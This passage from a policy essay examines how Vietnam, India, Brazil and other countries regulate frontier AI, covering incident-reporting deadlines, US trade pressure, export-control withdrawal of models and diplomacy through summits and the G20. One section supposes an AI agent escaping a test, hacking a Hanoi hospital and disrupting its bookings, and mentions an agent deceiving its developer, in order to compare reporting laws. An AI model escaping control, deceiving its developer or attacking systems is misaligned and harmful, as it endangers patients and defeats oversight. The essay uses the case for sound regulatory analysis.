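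Worldcoin is a more troubling example, although it is an identity system, not an AI model. Its developer, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, recruited many of its first users in countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan, and rewarded people for letting it scan their irises. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the company to delete the data it had collected there.

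A frontier developer might have done something similar without anyone noticing. Of the countries covered here, only Vietnam has a general duty to notify the government before launching certain AI systems, and that duty does not cover tests.

### Different deadlines and conflicting duties

Several reporting rules could apply to one accident. Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test, hacks into a hospital in Hanoi and shuts down its booking system for three days, but nobody is hurt.

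| Rule | Deadline | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Probably not, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU code | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if harm outside Europe counts |
| Vietnam's AI law | 72 hours for a loss of control | Yes, if the law reaches a developer abroad |

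A developer can satisfy all of these duties by reporting within 72 hours in enough detail, and the extra paperwork is trivial for a company of this size. The example also supports the argument that these regimes strengthen global safety norms, because Vietnam's law covers the case most clearly and the American laws probably miss it.

Rules on where a model runs are harder to reconcile with global safety norms. Vietnam's prime minister can require important AI applications to run on national infrastructure. The developer of a closed model would then have to install its parameters in Vietnam or lose the customer. Each new copy gives thieves another target, and the Seoul commitments and the American laws both treat securing unreleased parameters as a safety measure. Many developers would probably stay out. A hospital might then choose an open-weight model from a company that has published no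 safety framework, which would be worse for safety than using a closed model on a foreign server.

### Light rules and limited attention

India's preference for "innovation over restraint" and ASEAN's voluntary guides could weaken the norms by making binding rules look unnecessary, but neither stopped California, New York or the EU from legislating. Vietnam missed a chance to extend the norms when it dropped its draft duties on general-purpose models, but this did not weaken them where they already apply.

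Influence seems to run mainly from the United States to these countries. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the White House accord as formalised industry self-regulation. An Indian minister who prefers voluntary measures can now cite the American president's example. But India's top IT official cited US restrictions on frontier models in July when he called for binding guardrails.

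Officials who work on deepfakes have less time to address AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, but few officials in Brazil or India would otherwise be testing frontier models. Training staff to regulate image generators may even help, because they learn to demand test results and check them.

### American trade pressure

The Trump administration has punished Brazil partly for the way it enforces digital rules. On 1 June 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found several Brazilian practices unreasonable or discriminatory under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices it finds unfair. One was that Brazilian courts had ordered American social media companies to remove political content, fined them, restricted their access to their Brazilian assets and in one case shut down a site (USTR, 2026). On 15 July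 USTR imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, also citing deforestation, ethanol and other trade disputes (USTR, 2026). The duties were due to take effect on 22 July, with exemptions for many agricultural, energy and industrial products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026).

The US trade office did not list Brazil's AI bill among its findings. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) notes that the office also made no finding "at this time" on the Brazilian Supreme Court's June 2025 platform ruling or on limits to data transfers. American companies want the office to go further. NetChoice, an industry group, complained to it about "protectionist AI regulations with licensing fees", probably meaning the bill's payments to authors.

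The findings still matter for AI safety because Brazil made X obey its orders in 2024 by freezing bank accounts and suspending the platform. It would need the same powers against a developer that ignored an order to withdraw a dangerous model. A government that expects tariffs in return may hesitate to use those powers, even when its order has nothing to do with political speech.

Brazil has so far not given in to US pressure. Its government "strongly rejects" the claim that it disadvantages American companies (Congressional Research Service, *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices*). In July, members of the US House of Representatives wrote a letter criticising a Brazilian bill on competition in digital markets as a copy of European law (Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's Discriminatory Digital Regulations*, 2026). The Chamber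 of Deputies still passed the bill in early December.

Smaller economies have less room to refuse US trade terms. The United States has signed trade agreements with Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia and announced frameworks for others with India, Thailand and Vietnam, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). Malaysia's agreement, signed in October 2025, bars it from requiring American companies to hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. Malaysia could still test a public chatbot, as it could have done with Grok, but a regulator that wanted to examine the model itself might face an objection under the agreement.

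The United States is separately investigating Vietnam over intellectual property, in a case that EY's *USTR issues Section 301 determination on Brazil* (2026) dates to 29 May. The case could lead to tariffs just as Vietnam starts to enforce its AI law. The trade office's 2026 list of foreign trade barriers also includes the data laws of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, according to Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group. Nigeria and Brazil have used their data laws against Meta, X and TikTok, so American trade pressure applies to the rules that have worked best.

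### Dependence on models that Washington can withdraw

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the national security law website Lawfare. Users in Brazil and India had no say in the decision.

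Such an order can protect people in countries that cannot stop a dangerous release themselves. It also shows that a foreign hospital or bank can lose a model overnight for reasons that its own government cannot examine or appeal. Governments worried about this will want models that nobody can switch off, which in practice often means open-weight models, many of them Chinese, whose safeguards can be removed. The US government may therefore weaken safety norms abroad when it enforces safety at home without consulting or warning the countries affected.

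Advance notice would reduce the damage. Unless the danger was too urgent, the American government could tell affected governments why it was withdrawing a model and give hospitals time to switch. It has similar arrangements with close allies in other areas of security, but India, Brazil and Kenya have little reason to expect them for AI.

### Summits and the network of safety institutes

Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines have taken part in safety diplomacy since the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where they signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, agreed in Seoul six months later to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping to build biological and chemical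 weapons. The governments never agreed on the thresholds, and the rich countries are as responsible for this failure as the others.

India hosted the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the first of these summits in the Global South. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access to AI and its benefits. Under the accompanying Frontier Commitments, companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages and local settings. Better tests in languages such as Hindi or Swahili would help the people who use these models, and no other set of commitments had emphasised them as much. But the commitments add nothing to the Seoul promises on dangerous capabilities and have no deadlines or penalties.

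The summits' names changed from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Impact" in New Delhi. France had already renamed its 2025 summit the "AI Action Summit", and the United States had refused to sign the declaration there, so India is not solely responsible for the shift. But India's agenda did fit the wider retreat from discussing catastrophic risks.

The network of safety institutes does more technical work. Singapore was the only country from Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America or South Asia to sign the 2024 statement that led to the network (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). Kenya joined as a founding member that November, but Brazil, India and Vietnam did not. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker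 outside English. This work contributes to global safety norms. By joining the network, Brazil and India could also learn how to read a developer's model report.

### The UN, BRICS and the G20

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. One of them is Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind India's AI guidelines. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot inspect a model or prescribe rules. It is useful to countries without a safety institute because it gives them an assessment of the risks from a body in which they have a voice.

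The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders want the UN at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's right to regulate, and wider access to technology, including open-source AI. These aims respond to the dependence that the June 2026 order exposed. They do little to strengthen the four norms, and a strong emphasis on national sovereignty could make it harder to agree on outside inspections of any country's developers, including China's.

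The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, so it overlaps with most of the norms. Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union are all G20 members, and G20 texts need consensus, so they could influence the wording far more than they could in Seoul, where the companies made the promises.

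Consensus also gives the United States a veto, and a G20 text would not bind anyone. These members could most usefully ask for a promise that developers will report a serious incident to the government of the country where the harm occurs, as well as to their own government. This would be a small burden on developers, and it would give Vietnam or Kenya information that the Seoul commitments and the American laws do not guarantee them.
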